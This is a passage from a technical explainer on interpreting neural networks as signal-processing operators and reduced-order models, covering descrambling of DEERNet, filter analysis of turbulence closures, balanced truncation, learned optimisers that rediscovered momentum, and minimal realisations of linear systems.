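The first four Chebyshev polynomials are $1$, $x$, $2x^2-1$ and $4x^3-3x$. Each one wiggles between −1 and 1 once more than the last. The network uses fewer of them than a grid of 256 distances could represent. Leaving out the fastest wiggles regularises the problem by keeping the output smooth. The final function $F_2$ then turns the wiggles into positive peaks. Amey and colleagues say they don't know why training arrived at Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

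Apart from details such as signs and shifts, they found the same operations in each of the 100 networks that DEERNet uses to estimate its uncertainty. They concluded that the network was "completely interpreted".

### A replica made by hand

To check their reading, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the network from standard parts. One filter removes the background and another removes the noise. A matrix $T$ then converts the cleaned signal into distances. They calculated $T$ from simulated pairs of signals and distance curves by minimising

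$$\lVert TS - Q\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert T\rVert^2$$

where $S$ contains the signals, $Q$ the correct distance curves, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that stops $T$ from amplifying noise. On a simulated recording, the replica's distance curve was in "reasonable agreement" with the correct one. Across a large collection of recordings, the filters occasionally needed different frequency limits to match the network's performance. Amey and colleagues could always give a physical reason for these adjustments, but the network itself handles every recording with the same weights.

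The replica shows that the proposed operations can solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses them. The matrix $T$ comes from the physics of the experiment rather than from the network's weights, and it combines the frequency correction and the conversion to distances in one step. It would therefore work just as well if the network did neither in the proposed way. Conventional solvers also agree well with DEERNet, but that agreement doesn't show that DEERNet contains one. A stricter test would run the network and the replica on the same difficult recordings and check whether they make the same mistakes.

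### How much comes from the smoothness rule?

Descrambling looks for smooth signals and finds sine waves, which are very smooth. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, worked out how closely the two are connected. They proved that with enough data, an exact solution to the smoothness problem is

$$P = T U^{\mathsf T}$$

in which $T$ is now a list of oscillations from slowest to fastest. $U$ lists the principal components of the layer's output, the patterns that account for most of its variation, from strongest to weakest. The rotation therefore replaces the strongest pattern with the slowest oscillation, the second strongest with the next slowest, and so on.

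The singular value decomposition of the weight table is $W_1 = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, with the input patterns in $V$, their strengths in $\Sigma$ and the hidden patterns in $U$. If the input is pure noise, descrambling turns this into $T\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where the hidden patterns in $T$ are oscillations. This would happen even if the weights were random. The sine waves on the input side of the second layer may also be a product of descrambling, because a smoothness rule arranged that side too.

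Sule and colleagues also computed $P$ for DEERNet in four ways, three by gradual optimisation and one by the exact formula. The four rotations looked different but gave nearly the same picture of the first layer. Before descrambling, components outside a narrow band of low output frequencies had a relative size of 0.79. Optimisation reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.08, and the exact formula reduced it to 0.01. Concentrating the signal at low frequencies satisfies the smoothness rule, so the sharper band mainly shows that the formula solved the problem more accurately, though Sule and colleagues regard it as a clearer explanation.

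The claims about the input side are much safer. A rotation doesn't change the total size of the hidden signals, so if a constant input produces almost nothing in $PW_1$, it produces almost nothing in $W_1$ either. We could confirm the notch and the removal of high frequencies without descrambling, by feeding sine waves into the raw first layer and measuring the total size of the output.

The cube-root pattern also has some independent support. Sule and colleagues compared $V$, which rotating the hidden units does not change, with the corresponding patterns of the physical formula $\gamma(r,t)$. The Fourier transforms of both contained similar curved streaks that follow a cubic law, although the network's were noisier. The researchers expected this match from a theory of linear networks, which DEERNet fits only approximately. The match suggests that the first layer learned to undo part of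 the physics of the measurement.

Singular vectors need descrambling only on the hidden side of each table, although Amey and colleagues argued that they are never informative without it. The first layer's input patterns already lie along the time axis, and the second layer's output patterns already lie along the distance axis. Sule and colleagues obtained the polynomial-like patterns directly from the second layer's outputs, so the smoothness rule did not produce them. The evidence that they are specifically Chebyshev polynomials is weak, because each pattern overlapped with several neighbouring polynomials among the first 20 instead of matching a single one. Other families of polynomials also look much the same. For example, the Legendre polynomial $(3x^2-1)/2$ is a parabola like $T_2$, and it equals a mixture of two Chebyshev polynomials, $\tfrac34 T_2 + \tfrac14 T_0$.

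### Beyond the two-layer network

Amey and colleagues also descrambled a three-layer DEERNet. Its first and last layers resembled those of the smaller network, while the middle layer reversed the phases of some frequencies and left others alone. They suggested a geometric reason for the middle layer. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, are either rotations, with determinant 1, or reflections, with determinant −1. Small training steps can't turn one kind into the other, which is a problem if training starts with the wrong kind, and an extra layer could get around this. They found that the middle layer's matrix has a negative determinant, as this explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak because about half of all random matrices do too.

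Amey and colleagues' other example was the small speech denoiser described earlier. Neighbouring frequencies in speech can differ sharply, so smoothness was the wrong criterion. They instead looked for a rotation that makes the hidden signals as similar as possible to the inputs, which puts large weights on the diagonal of the table. Only about half of the table's total size ended up there, and that half acts as a soft low-pass filter. The rest seems to average or cancel the same frequency across different moments, but they left the details to specialists in signal processing.

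Nobody seems to have scaled descrambling up to a large network since then. Sule and colleagues returned to the two-layer DEERNet and warn that the method can miss nonlinear operations and patterns spread over several layers. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) takes a related approach to small networks that update a hidden state step by step. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that, where possible, no coordinate affects another. For the two-unit integrator described earlier, these coordinates would be the sum and the difference of the activations. The method derives them from how the network updates its state, without assuming that signals should be smooth. Whether any choice of coordinates is correct is a more general problem.

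### Filters in turbulence closures

The ordering problem is less severe in convolutional layers. Each layer produces several maps, called channels, in which neighbouring numbers correspond to neighbouring positions. The weights form small tables called kernels, which the layer slides across the maps. A kernel is an impulse response, so its Fourier transform is a transfer function. Sule and colleagues showed that for noise-like data, descrambling a convolutional layer only reorders its units.

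In one dimension, three kernels illustrate the main types of filter. The kernel 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 is the moving average, a low-pass filter that preserves slow variation better than fast. The kernel −1, 2, −1 is a high-pass filter. It deletes constants and multiplies the fastest oscillation, which has a period of two samples, by 4. The kernel 1, 0, −1 is a band-pass filter. It deletes both constants and the fastest oscillation, and responds most strongly to a period of four samples.

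Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, analysed closures for two-dimensional turbulence this way. They simulated each flow on a fine grid, with 512 to 2,048 points per side, and then reduced it to 128 points per side. The network has eleven layers. Each of the nine hidden layers has 64 input channels and 64 output channels, connected by 4,096 kernels of 5 by 5 points.

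A closure trained on one flow usually fails on a very different one. In transfer learning, researchers retrain part of the network on a little data from the new flow and freeze the rest. Subel and colleagues tried this on three pairs of flows, training each network on 2,000 snapshots of one flow and then retraining it on 200 of the other. In the table, a higher Reynolds number means weaker viscosity and therefore finer eddies, and the wavenumber is the number of waves that fit across the box.

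| Original flow | New flow | Best choice of layers to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence that dies away | Turbulence that a force keeps going | 2 and 5 | 10 |
| Reynolds number 1,000 | Reynolds number 100,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Force at wavenumber 25 | Force at wavenumber 4 | 2 | 10 |

Without retraining, simulations of the new flows had the wrong distribution of energy across scales, especially above wavenumber 10. Retraining the best layers corrected this almost as well as training a new network on 2,000 snapshots. The choice of layer mattered most for the first pair, where retraining layer 10 was no better than not retraining. For the third pair, even retraining layer 10 was good enough when the closure ran inside a simulation. The usual advice, which comes from image classifiers, is to retrain the last layers because the early ones detect features common to all images.

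Subel and colleagues used spectra to find out what went wrong in layer 10. All three new flows required different closure outputs at large scales. Retraining layer 2 changed the spectrum of the last hidden layer's activations at most scales, including the large ones. Retraining layer 10 barely changed this spectrum for the first pair, and did not change it below wavenumber 10 for the other two.

They then found that retraining had changed only a few of the 4,096 kernels in a layer by much. In layer 2, almost all of the four most changed kernels in each network had been fairly inactive and became low-pass filters. In layer 10, the most changed kernels became high-pass or band-pass filters, or had no simple description. Layer 10 therefore failed because it didn't gain the low-pass filters it needed.

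The kernels in layer 10 did not become low-pass filters, although they are the same size as those in layer 2 and could have done so. To find out why, Subel and colleagues changed the weights of different layers in random directions and measured the error on the new flow. The error stayed fairly low and varied smoothly for layer 2, but was much higher for the deepest layers. Training could therefore find good new weights more easily in layer 2. They recommend this test for choosing a layer before retraining, though they tried it on the same three pairs of flows from which they got the idea. They also expect that some or all of their findings will not hold for other networks and tasks.

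Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, studied a simplified ocean with two layers of water. Their nine-layer network predicts the effect of missing eddies in both layers of water. They trained it on 40,000 snapshots of an ocean full of round eddies, then tested it on one ocean with larger eddies and two with long east–west jets. For each new ocean, they retrained only layer 2 of the network, with 2% or 10% as much data. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true effects in the lower water layer.

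| New ocean | New network, full data | Original network | Layer 2 retrained, 2% | Layer 2 retrained, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger eddies | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Jets, first case | 0.923 | 0.634 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Jets, second case | 0.960 | 0.835 | 0.931 | 0.938 |

The original network needed retraining even for the case in the first row, where its error was more than three times that of a new network. The correlation doesn't show this because it ignores the overall size of a prediction. Retraining removed the difference. Darman and colleagues traced such failures to activations that were too weak, starting in the early layers and continuing through to the output. Retraining made many layer-2 kernels respond more strongly at their peak wavenumber and moved the peak of many others towards larger scales. In ten-year ocean simulations, retraining improved the distribution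 of energy in two of the three cases. In the third, the original network already did as well as the retrained one.

The kernels were again low-pass filters, high-pass filters and Gabor filters, which are band-pass filters that respond to ripples in a particular direction. All three types appeared whether the network was trained on eddies or jets. This is weak evidence, because a kernel only five points wide has a transfer function with few peaks. Most kernels will therefore fit one of these labels, and a network with random weights would contain all three types. The changes from retraining are better evidence because they match differences between the flows.

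Longer kernels can be much harder to label. In *TFN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faulty bearings from vibrations whose energy lay mostly in four frequency bands. The first layer of an ordinary convolutional network learned to emphasise only one of them. They then forced every kernel in the first layer to be a short burst of oscillation, so that training adjusted mainly its frequency. With the two most readable kinds of burst, the layer emphasised all four bands, and the forced designs also diagnosed faults more accurately. But each kernel was a band-pass filter from the start, so the trained kernels could show only which frequencies training had selected.

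### What nonlinear activations do to the filters

Descriptions of weights as filters leave out the nonlinear functions between the layers. The small network in the discussion of Jacobians, which computes a sum and a difference and then recombines them, shows how misleading this can be. If we descramble it with

$$P = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

then $PW_1$ is $\sqrt2$ times the identity and $W_2P^{-1}$ is the identity divided by $\sqrt2$. Each layer now looks like a plain copy, and so does the whole network. Yet for the input 1, 3 the real output is 2, 2. Inserting $P^{-1}P$ changed nothing, but the two readable tables have $P^{-1}$, the nonlinear function and $P$ between them, and we can cancel the rotations only if the function is linear.

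The same gap exists in DEERNet. How much it matters depends on the size of the signals, because the hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear for small inputs. An input of 0.3 gives 0.29, but an input of 1 gives 0.76.

The turbulence closures use the function that sets negative values to zero, which creates new frequencies. Take an oscillation with a period of eight samples:

$$1,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ -0.71,\ -1,\ -0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71$$

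Setting the negative values to zero leaves

$$1,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.71$$

This sequence contains the original oscillation at half its size, a constant of 0.30, an oscillation of period four with size 0.25, and one of period two with size 0.05. If the next layer passes only period four, its output is an oscillation a quarter the size of the original. The list of filters predicts no output, because the original input contained nothing of period four.

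Subel and colleagues derived the general rule. Let $h$ be a channel after filtering and $m$ a mask that is 1 where $h$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The activation is $g = m\,h$, and its spectrum is the convolution of the two spectra:

$$\hat g = \hat m * \hat h$$

Every frequency in the mask combines with every frequency in the filtered signal. The mask depends on the input, which is also why the denoisers discussed earlier have a different filter for every image.

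When Subel and colleagues compared spectra before and after this step, they found that retraining had worked mostly through changes in the linear filters. The masks played a significant part only for the first pair of flows. But this result concerns what retraining changed, and the closure as a whole could not work without the nonlinear steps. The missing eddies affect the larger flow through products of velocities and gradients of vorticity, the local spin of the fluid. Multiplying waves produces new ones:

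$$\cos 3x\,\cos 5x = \tfrac12\cos 2x + \tfrac12\cos 8x$$

No chain of time- or space-invariant filters can turn wavenumbers 3 and 5 into 2 and 8. A network could do it by using the identity

$$ab = \tfrac14\left[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\right]$$

The network would add and subtract two filtered maps and approximate the squares with several of its activation functions. To find out whether a closure does this, we would have to know which maps each channel combines and with what signs, because the number of low-pass, band-pass and high-pass kernels would be the same either way.

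## Can a network be explained by a smaller system that does the same thing?

Listing a network's filters does not show what they do in combination, so another approach is to find and study a much smaller system that turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. Engineers call such a system a reduced-order model. They usually build one to save computing time, but a system with two internal variables should also be easier to understand than one with a hundred.

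### Which internal variables matter

For linear systems, a method called balanced truncation shows which internal variables to keep and puts a limit on the error from dropping the rest. It applies to systems with a memory:

$$h[n+1] = A\,h[n] + B\,x[n], \qquad y[n] = C\,h[n] + D\,x[n]$$

The list $h$ is the state, which is everything the system keeps from earlier steps. The table $A$ determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and $B$ determines how the input affects the state. The output depends on the state through $C$ and directly on the input through $D$. The three-point moving average has this form, with the two previous inputs as its state.

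An internal variable matters only if the input can change it and the output depends on it. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, explain the standard measures of both, two tables called Gramians:

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B B^{\mathsf T} (A^{\mathsf T})^i, \qquad Q = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (A^{\mathsf T})^i C^{\mathsf T} C A^i$$

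$P$ measures reachability, or how strongly inputs excite each direction in the state. $Q$ measures observability, or how strongly each direction affects later outputs. In the moving average, every input spends one sample in each of the two memory slots, so both slots are equally reachable. A number in the newer slot contributes a third of its value to each of two later outputs, while a number in the older slot contributes a third of its value to only one. The diagonal entries of $Q$ are therefore 2/9 and 1/9.

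Neither measure is reliable alone, because both depend on the units of the internal variables. If we multiply an internal variable by 100 and divide its effect on the output by 100, the system behaves as before, but the variable looks 10,000 times more reachable and 10,000 times less observable. This rescaling does not change the eigenvalues of $PQ$. Their square roots are the Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure reachability and observability jointly. For the moving average, they are 0.54 and 0.21.

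Balanced truncation chooses new coordinates in which $P$ and $Q$ are the same diagonal table, with the Hankel singular values along the diagonal. It then keeps the first $r$ variables and deletes the others. If the system is stable, meaning that its memory of past inputs fades, the error obeys

$$\lVert y - \hat y \rVert \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\lVert x \rVert$$

where $\hat y$ is the reduced system's output and the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares. Take a system with Hankel singular values 1, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.002. If we keep two states, the error is at most 2 × 0.012 = 0.024 times the size of the input. If we keep one, the limit rises to 0.824, and no linear system with a single state can bring the worst-case error below 0.4. The moving average has no good one-state approximation either, since dropping one of its states costs between 0.21 and 0.41.

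Some variables can be removed without introducing any error. In the two-unit integrator described earlier, if the output is the sum of the two activations, their difference never affects it. Removing every variable that the input can't affect or that never affects the output leaves what engineers call a minimal realisation.

### Networks made of linear systems

State-space sequence models are networks for long sequences such as text and audio. Each layer contains a linear system of the kind above, with nonlinear functions between the layers. The error bound therefore holds exactly for the linear system in each layer, but not for the network as a whole.

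Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that ordinary training produces Hankel singular values that decline slowly, so almost every state matters. They then trained networks with a penalty on the sum of these values, which concentrates importance in a few states. The networks received each image as a sequence of pixels. The table gives their accuracy after 80% of the states were removed.

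| Task | Accuracy by guessing | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | 10% | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 50% | 51.3% | 87.0% |
| Whether a path joins two points (16,384 pixels) | 50% | 50.2% | 54.0% |

On the path task, the penalty helped only when the system was reduced less. With 60% of the states removed, accuracy was 87.7% after training with the penalty and 56.1% after ordinary training.

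These results are discouraging for explaining an existing network. Hankel singular values are the same in all coordinates, so if they decline slowly, no change of coordinates will reveal a small linear system in the layer. Training with the penalty produces a different network, and the reduced model describes that network, not the original. Schwerdtner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that nonlinear transformations might do better on networks trained without the penalty.

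Chahine and colleagues truncate the state during training. On photographs, they reduced the state from 384 variables to about 93 and got 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full model and 81.8% for a model that started with 93 variables. Early truncation did little harm because variables that scored low early in training rarely became important later. On some other tasks, the large state was unnecessary. On a shorter path task, a model with about 51 variables reached 97.9% whether it started at that size or shrank to it during training, and the full model with 256 variables reached 98.3%.

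### What ordinary networks lose

Most networks have no linear system inside them, and many have no time steps either. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) treat depth as time, so each layer's activations are the state at the next time step. They measure reachability by how much the activations vary across a sample of inputs, and observability by the Jacobian from the layer to the outputs, squared and averaged over the sample. They combine the two measures and keep enough directions to account for 99.99% of the total score.

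In a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, the inputs reached 998 directions and the outputs depended on 661, but only 277 passed the combined test. In a photograph classifier with 4,608 hidden units, 1,339 directions passed the combined test. Hamadouche and Hussain then compared several ways of using these numbers.

| Version | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.60% | 54.45% |
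| Original, with activations restricted to the chosen directions | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Original, cut down to the same number of units | 34.50% | 11.40% |
| New network of the reduced size, trained from scratch | 95.45% | 54.44% |

Restricting the original network's activations shows that the discarded directions contribute little to its accuracy. Removing whole units instead ruins the network, at least before further training, which suggests that the important directions are mixtures of many units. The new network gets only its layer widths from the original. It is nearly as accurate, but that doesn't make it a description of the original, because two networks that are each right on about 54% of the photographs could both be right on as few as 9% of them.

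For nonlinear networks, the error bound no longer holds, and the scores depend on the sample, so a direction that looks unimportant may matter for unusual inputs. Part of the reduction comes from the task, because a classifier with ten outputs can depend on at most ten directions in its last hidden layer, and both networks kept exactly ten there. A denoiser or a weather model has about as many outputs as inputs, so it doesn't have this bottleneck, and its Jacobians take much more computation.

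*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) linearises the network at one input at a time, computes both Gramians, and ranks the hidden units by importance. Its two examples have four and six hidden units. In the larger one, the leading Hankel singular value fell from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input moved from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2), and different units became important.

The method reveals less about the network's interior than it seems to. Let $B$ be the Jacobian from the input to the hidden units and $C$ the one from the hidden units to the output. For a network without memory, the Gramians are $BB^{\mathsf T}$ and $C^{\mathsf T}C$, and the nonzero eigenvalues of their product equal those of $J^{\mathsf T}J$, where $J = CB$ is the Jacobian of the whole network. Moon's Hankel singular values are therefore the singular values of $J$, and any network with the same Jacobian has the same ones.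 His ranking of units counts only direct effects on the output, so units in earlier layers get an observability of zero, yet a first-layer unit ranked highest in both examples. In the smaller example, which has a single input, the ranking depends only on how strongly the input affects each unit.

### Optimisers that rediscovered momentum

Reduction has explained some networks well, including learned optimisers. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. It receives the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to a weight, and returns a change in that weight. People usually write this rule by hand, but a learned optimiser is itself a network trained to do the same job. It keeps an internal state and turns a sequence of gradients into a sequence of weight changes, so it computes an operator.

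In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained learned optimisers for four tasks: linear regression, finding the minimum of a function shaped like a curved valley, training a classifier for points in a plane, and training a classifier for handwritten digits. The learned optimisers outperformed three hand-designed ones that the researchers had tuned for each task.

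To see how they worked, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that do not change while the gradient stays at zero. Near a fixed point the network is almost linear, and its state separates into directions that evolve independently:

$$v[n+1] = \beta\,v[n] + \alpha\,g[n] + \text{constant}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient. This is the formula for momentum, a standard technique in which the optimiser accumulates recent gradients to keep moving the weight in a consistent direction. The number $\beta$ sets how fast the influence of old gradients fades. At $\beta = 0.9$, it halves about every seven steps. In three of the four optimisers, one or two directions seemed responsible for the behaviour near the fixed point. The optimiser for digits spread its momentum over several directions, and its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points.

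The researchers also plotted the weight change against the gradient for many states. The slope of this curve is the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimiser takes for a given gradient. For some tasks the curve flattened at large gradients. This effect, called gradient clipping, limits the damage from an occasional huge gradient. In the optimisers for linear regression and digits, the learning rate rose and then fell as the state drifted towards a fixed point, even with no gradient. People normally set this kind of learning-rate schedule by hand. Three of the optimisers also adapted their learning rate to the problem, because a run of large gradients pulled the state towards other fixed points where the learning rate was lower. Hand-written methods such as RMSProp also take smaller steps after large gradients, but they do so by dividing the gradient by a running average of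 gradient sizes.

The most complete explanation covers an optimiser for linear regression at a stage when it performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. One direction stood out, and its $\beta$ and $\alpha$ matched the best possible values for that family of problems, which can be derived mathematically. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran this direction by itself, as a system with a single internal variable, it matched the full network almost exactly. They had also shifted the full network's state along this direction, and the weight changes shifted as they would under momentum. The explanation therefore passes the test of matching the internal parts, and the derived values show why the operation suits the task.

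With more training, the same optimiser began to outperform momentum, and one variable was no longer enough to explain it. For the best optimisers, the researchers identified separate mechanisms but say they lack "a holistic picture of how these are stitched together". The optimiser for the digit classifier used different learning rates for different layers, but the researchers warn that this is only a correlation and that the optimiser may have been responding to something else that varies between layers.

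### A retina in three pathways

*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) reduces a network that predicts how cells in a salamander's retina respond to films of natural scenes. The network also reproduces several surprising responses to artificial stimuli that were not in its training data. For example, when a regularly flashing light skips a flash, the cell fires a large burst around when the missing flash was due.

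The network's first layer has 8 types of filter at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. Tanaka and colleagues began by dividing the output among these units. They fade the stimulus in from nothing and average each unit's effect on the output along the way. For the function $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, and multiplying it by $x$ gives 9, which is the right answer. The slope at 3 alone would give 18. Since the flashes fill the whole field of view, all units of one type have the same activation, and the researchers could add up their contributions. That left eight numbers:

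$$r(t) = \sum_{c=1}^{8} G_c(s)\,\left(W_c * s\right)(t)$$

where $r$ is the cell's firing rate, $s$ the stimulus, $W_c$ the filter of type $c$ and $G_c$ its average effect. Three filters accounted for the essential features of the burst, one that responds to darkening and two that respond to brightening. One of the brightening filters peaks early and is active only when the flashes are fast, while the other peaks later and is active at all flash rates. Together they shift the burst so that it arrives later when the flashes are further apart.

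Earlier theories don't explain this shift well. One required cells to adjust their own rhythm to the flashes, but recordings suggest that they don't. Another combined a pathway that responds to brightening with one that responds to darkening, but it predicted a shift only in the start of the burst, not in its peak. The reduced model therefore offers a new hypothesis that biologists can test. For three other stimuli (brighter flashes, a moving bar and a bar that suddenly reverses), the reduced circuits agreed with existing explanations that have experimental support.

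However, the small circuits still depend on the large network, because their weights $G_c$ change with the stimulus and computing them requires the full network. Each stimulus therefore has its own circuit, and no single circuit describes the retina. The share of the output assigned to a unit can also differ from how much the output would change if that unit were removed. For example, if the output is the product of two units that both equal 2, this method assigns each unit 2 of the total of 4, but removing either one reduces the output to 0.

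### Reductions that keep the nonlinearity

Linearising around a fixed point can't describe a network that chooses between two answers, because a linear system cannot have two separate fixed points. For example, the equation $\dot\eta = \eta - \eta^3$, in which $\dot\eta$ is the rate of change of $\eta$, has stable fixed points at 1 and −1. Its linear approximation at 0 is $\dot\eta = \eta$, under which $\eta$ grows forever.

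*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a curved surface in the activation space that attracts nearby states, and fits a polynomial equation for the motion along it. This method reduced a 100-unit network that makes decisions to one variable, and a 100-unit network that generates oscillations to two. For a requested frequency of 1.9 Hz, the oscillating network ran at 1.91 Hz and its reduced model at 1.92 Hz. The reduced model was less accurate at following individual trajectories, with a normalised error of about 0.5, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the reduced model of the decision network.

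Their third network has 256 units and remembers an angle. Neuroscientists had explained such networks by a ring attractor, a circle of resting states with one for each angle. Marraffa and colleagues point out that even a tiny change to the network would destroy such a continuous ring. In their two-variable model, the circle has only two resting states, one stable and one unstable, and the state moves slowly from the unstable one to the stable one. The two explanations agree over short delays, but if the two-variable model is right, the remembered angle should drift towards a single value over long enough delays.

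### From a network to a formula

The most compact replacement for a network is a formula. Symbolic regression searches through algebraic expressions for a short one that fits the data. With many variables the search becomes too slow to be practical, so *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies it separately to parts of a network. If two parts each require a search through a billion formulas, searching separately covers two billion formulas instead of the $10^{18}$ combinations in a joint search.

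They used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles. One subnetwork takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second subnetwork turns the sum into an acceleration. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, points out that these steps correspond to force and superposition in Newtonian mechanics. The researchers therefore built part of the explanation into the network in advance.

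Even so, the messages were not always forces. For particles moving in a plane, Cranmer and colleagues took the two message components that varied most and measured how well a linear combination of the true force components fitted them. In the table, 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no fit.

| Force | Messages of 100 numbers | Messages of 2 numbers | 100 numbers, with a penalty on message size |
|---|---|---|---|
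| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Inverse-square attraction | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

When the messages were compact, they usually matched the forces up to a rotation, and symbolic regression could recover the force laws. Without a restriction, the force may still have been present but spread over many of the messages' 100 components. The penalty failed completely for electric charges in both two and three dimensions, even though networks trained with it predicted most accurately in most of the simulations. An accurate network may therefore contain nothing useful for finding the force law.

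The method also needs a network whose parts have few inputs and meaningful roles. A turbulence closure takes in thousands of grid values and has no obvious equivalent of a message between two particles. Cranmer and colleagues mention other techniques for grid data, which assemble equations from a list of candidate derivatives, but leave them for future work. The right formula may also be long.

"Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases" also applied the method to a problem without a known answer. It trained a graph network on simulated dark matter and extracted a new formula that predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures. The formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. Their predictions therefore differ on such data, which makes the formula a poor description of the network there.

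### Description or replacement?

Tanaka and colleagues worry that modelling the brain with a deep network may only replace one complex system with another, "without understanding either". A small replacement partly avoids this problem, but it can still work differently from the original.

The three-point moving average shows how. One device stores the two previous inputs and averages them with the current one. A second device keeps a running total $s$, adds each new input to it and subtracts the input from three samples earlier:

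$$s[n] = s[n-1] + x[n] - x[n-3], \qquad y[n] = \tfrac13 s[n]$$

If both devices start from zero, their outputs are identical for every input. Adding 3 to a stored number in the first device raises its output by 1 for at most two samples, but adding 3 to the running total in the second raises its output by 1 forever. A small rounding error in the total would also persist. The minimal realisation of the second device is the first device, because no input can make the total differ from the sum of the three inputs it represents. Reduction therefore removes the running total, the variable that explains the second device's lasting error.

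To show that a small system describes a network, we need a rule that translates the network's activations into the small system's variables. We can then test these variables as we tested the sum in the two-unit integrator. Changing one of the variables should affect later outputs as the small system predicts, and changing the activations without changing any of the variables should have almost no effect. The second device fails this last test if we describe it as the first.

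The learned optimiser that resembled momentum comes closest to passing. Restricting activations to the chosen directions, as Hamadouche and Hussain did, is a partial version of the test, since it removes the discarded part without changing the rest. Their retrained networks are replacements, because there is no translation between the two sets of activations. The hand-built replica of DEERNet, calculated from the physics of the measurement, is also a replacement. Cranmer and colleagues replaced the graph network's subnetworks with their formulas, which would be a strong test, but they then refitted the constants to the data. A formula that works only after refitting could be a better description of the data than of the subnetwork it replaced.

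A faithful small system may still be hard to understand. After Schwerdtner and colleagues removed 80% of the states from their photograph classifier, about 460 states remained across six layers, with nonlinear functions in between. Even the two-variable polynomial for the oscillating network has 56 coefficients, and a reader would learn little from them. Marraffa and colleagues explained that network by recognising a limit cycle, which is a loop that attracts nearby states. Mathematicians already understand limit cycles from many other systems.

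Some large systems, however, are easy to understand. A moving average over 1,000 samples can be explained in one sentence, but its Hankel singular values decline so slowly that any linear system that approximates it needs at least 32 internal variables to keep the worst-case error below 1% of the input's size. By that measure, it is far more complex than the decision network, which needed only one variable.

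## Is there one correct internal description?

The device with a running total stored more than a moving average needs, and reduction removed the excess. Engineers have known since the 1960s that a linear system still has many possible descriptions after such a reduction, and exactly how those descriptions are related.

### One system, two stories

Take a system with two memories, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both receive every input. At each step $h_1$ keeps 90% of its contents and $h_2$ keeps 50%, and the output is their sum. In the notation of the previous section,

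$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An impulse of 1 produces the outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.85 and so on. Now turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, using $p = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt2$ as the internal variables:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

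The outputs are the same for every input, and the eigenvalues of $A$ are still 0.9 and 0.5, but the mechanism can now be described as a single store with a feedback loop instead of a slow memory and a fast memory working side by side. Only $p$ receives the input or contributes to the output. The hidden variable $q$ picks up some of what $p$ contains and passes it back later, which makes the response fade more slowly.

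The two descriptions also suggest different experiments, and each experiment gives the result its proponent expects. Someone who believes in two memories might set $h_2$ to zero, and the response to an impulse becomes 1, 0.9, 0.81. Someone who believes in the loop might set $q$ to zero, and the response becomes 2, 1.4, 0.98.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, stated the general result. All the smallest realisations of a linear, time-invariant system are the same apart from the choice of internal coordinates. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, gives the formula. For any two minimal realisations, there is exactly one invertible table $T$ such that

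$$\tilde A = T^{-1}AT, \qquad \tilde B = T^{-1}B, \qquad \tilde C = CT$$

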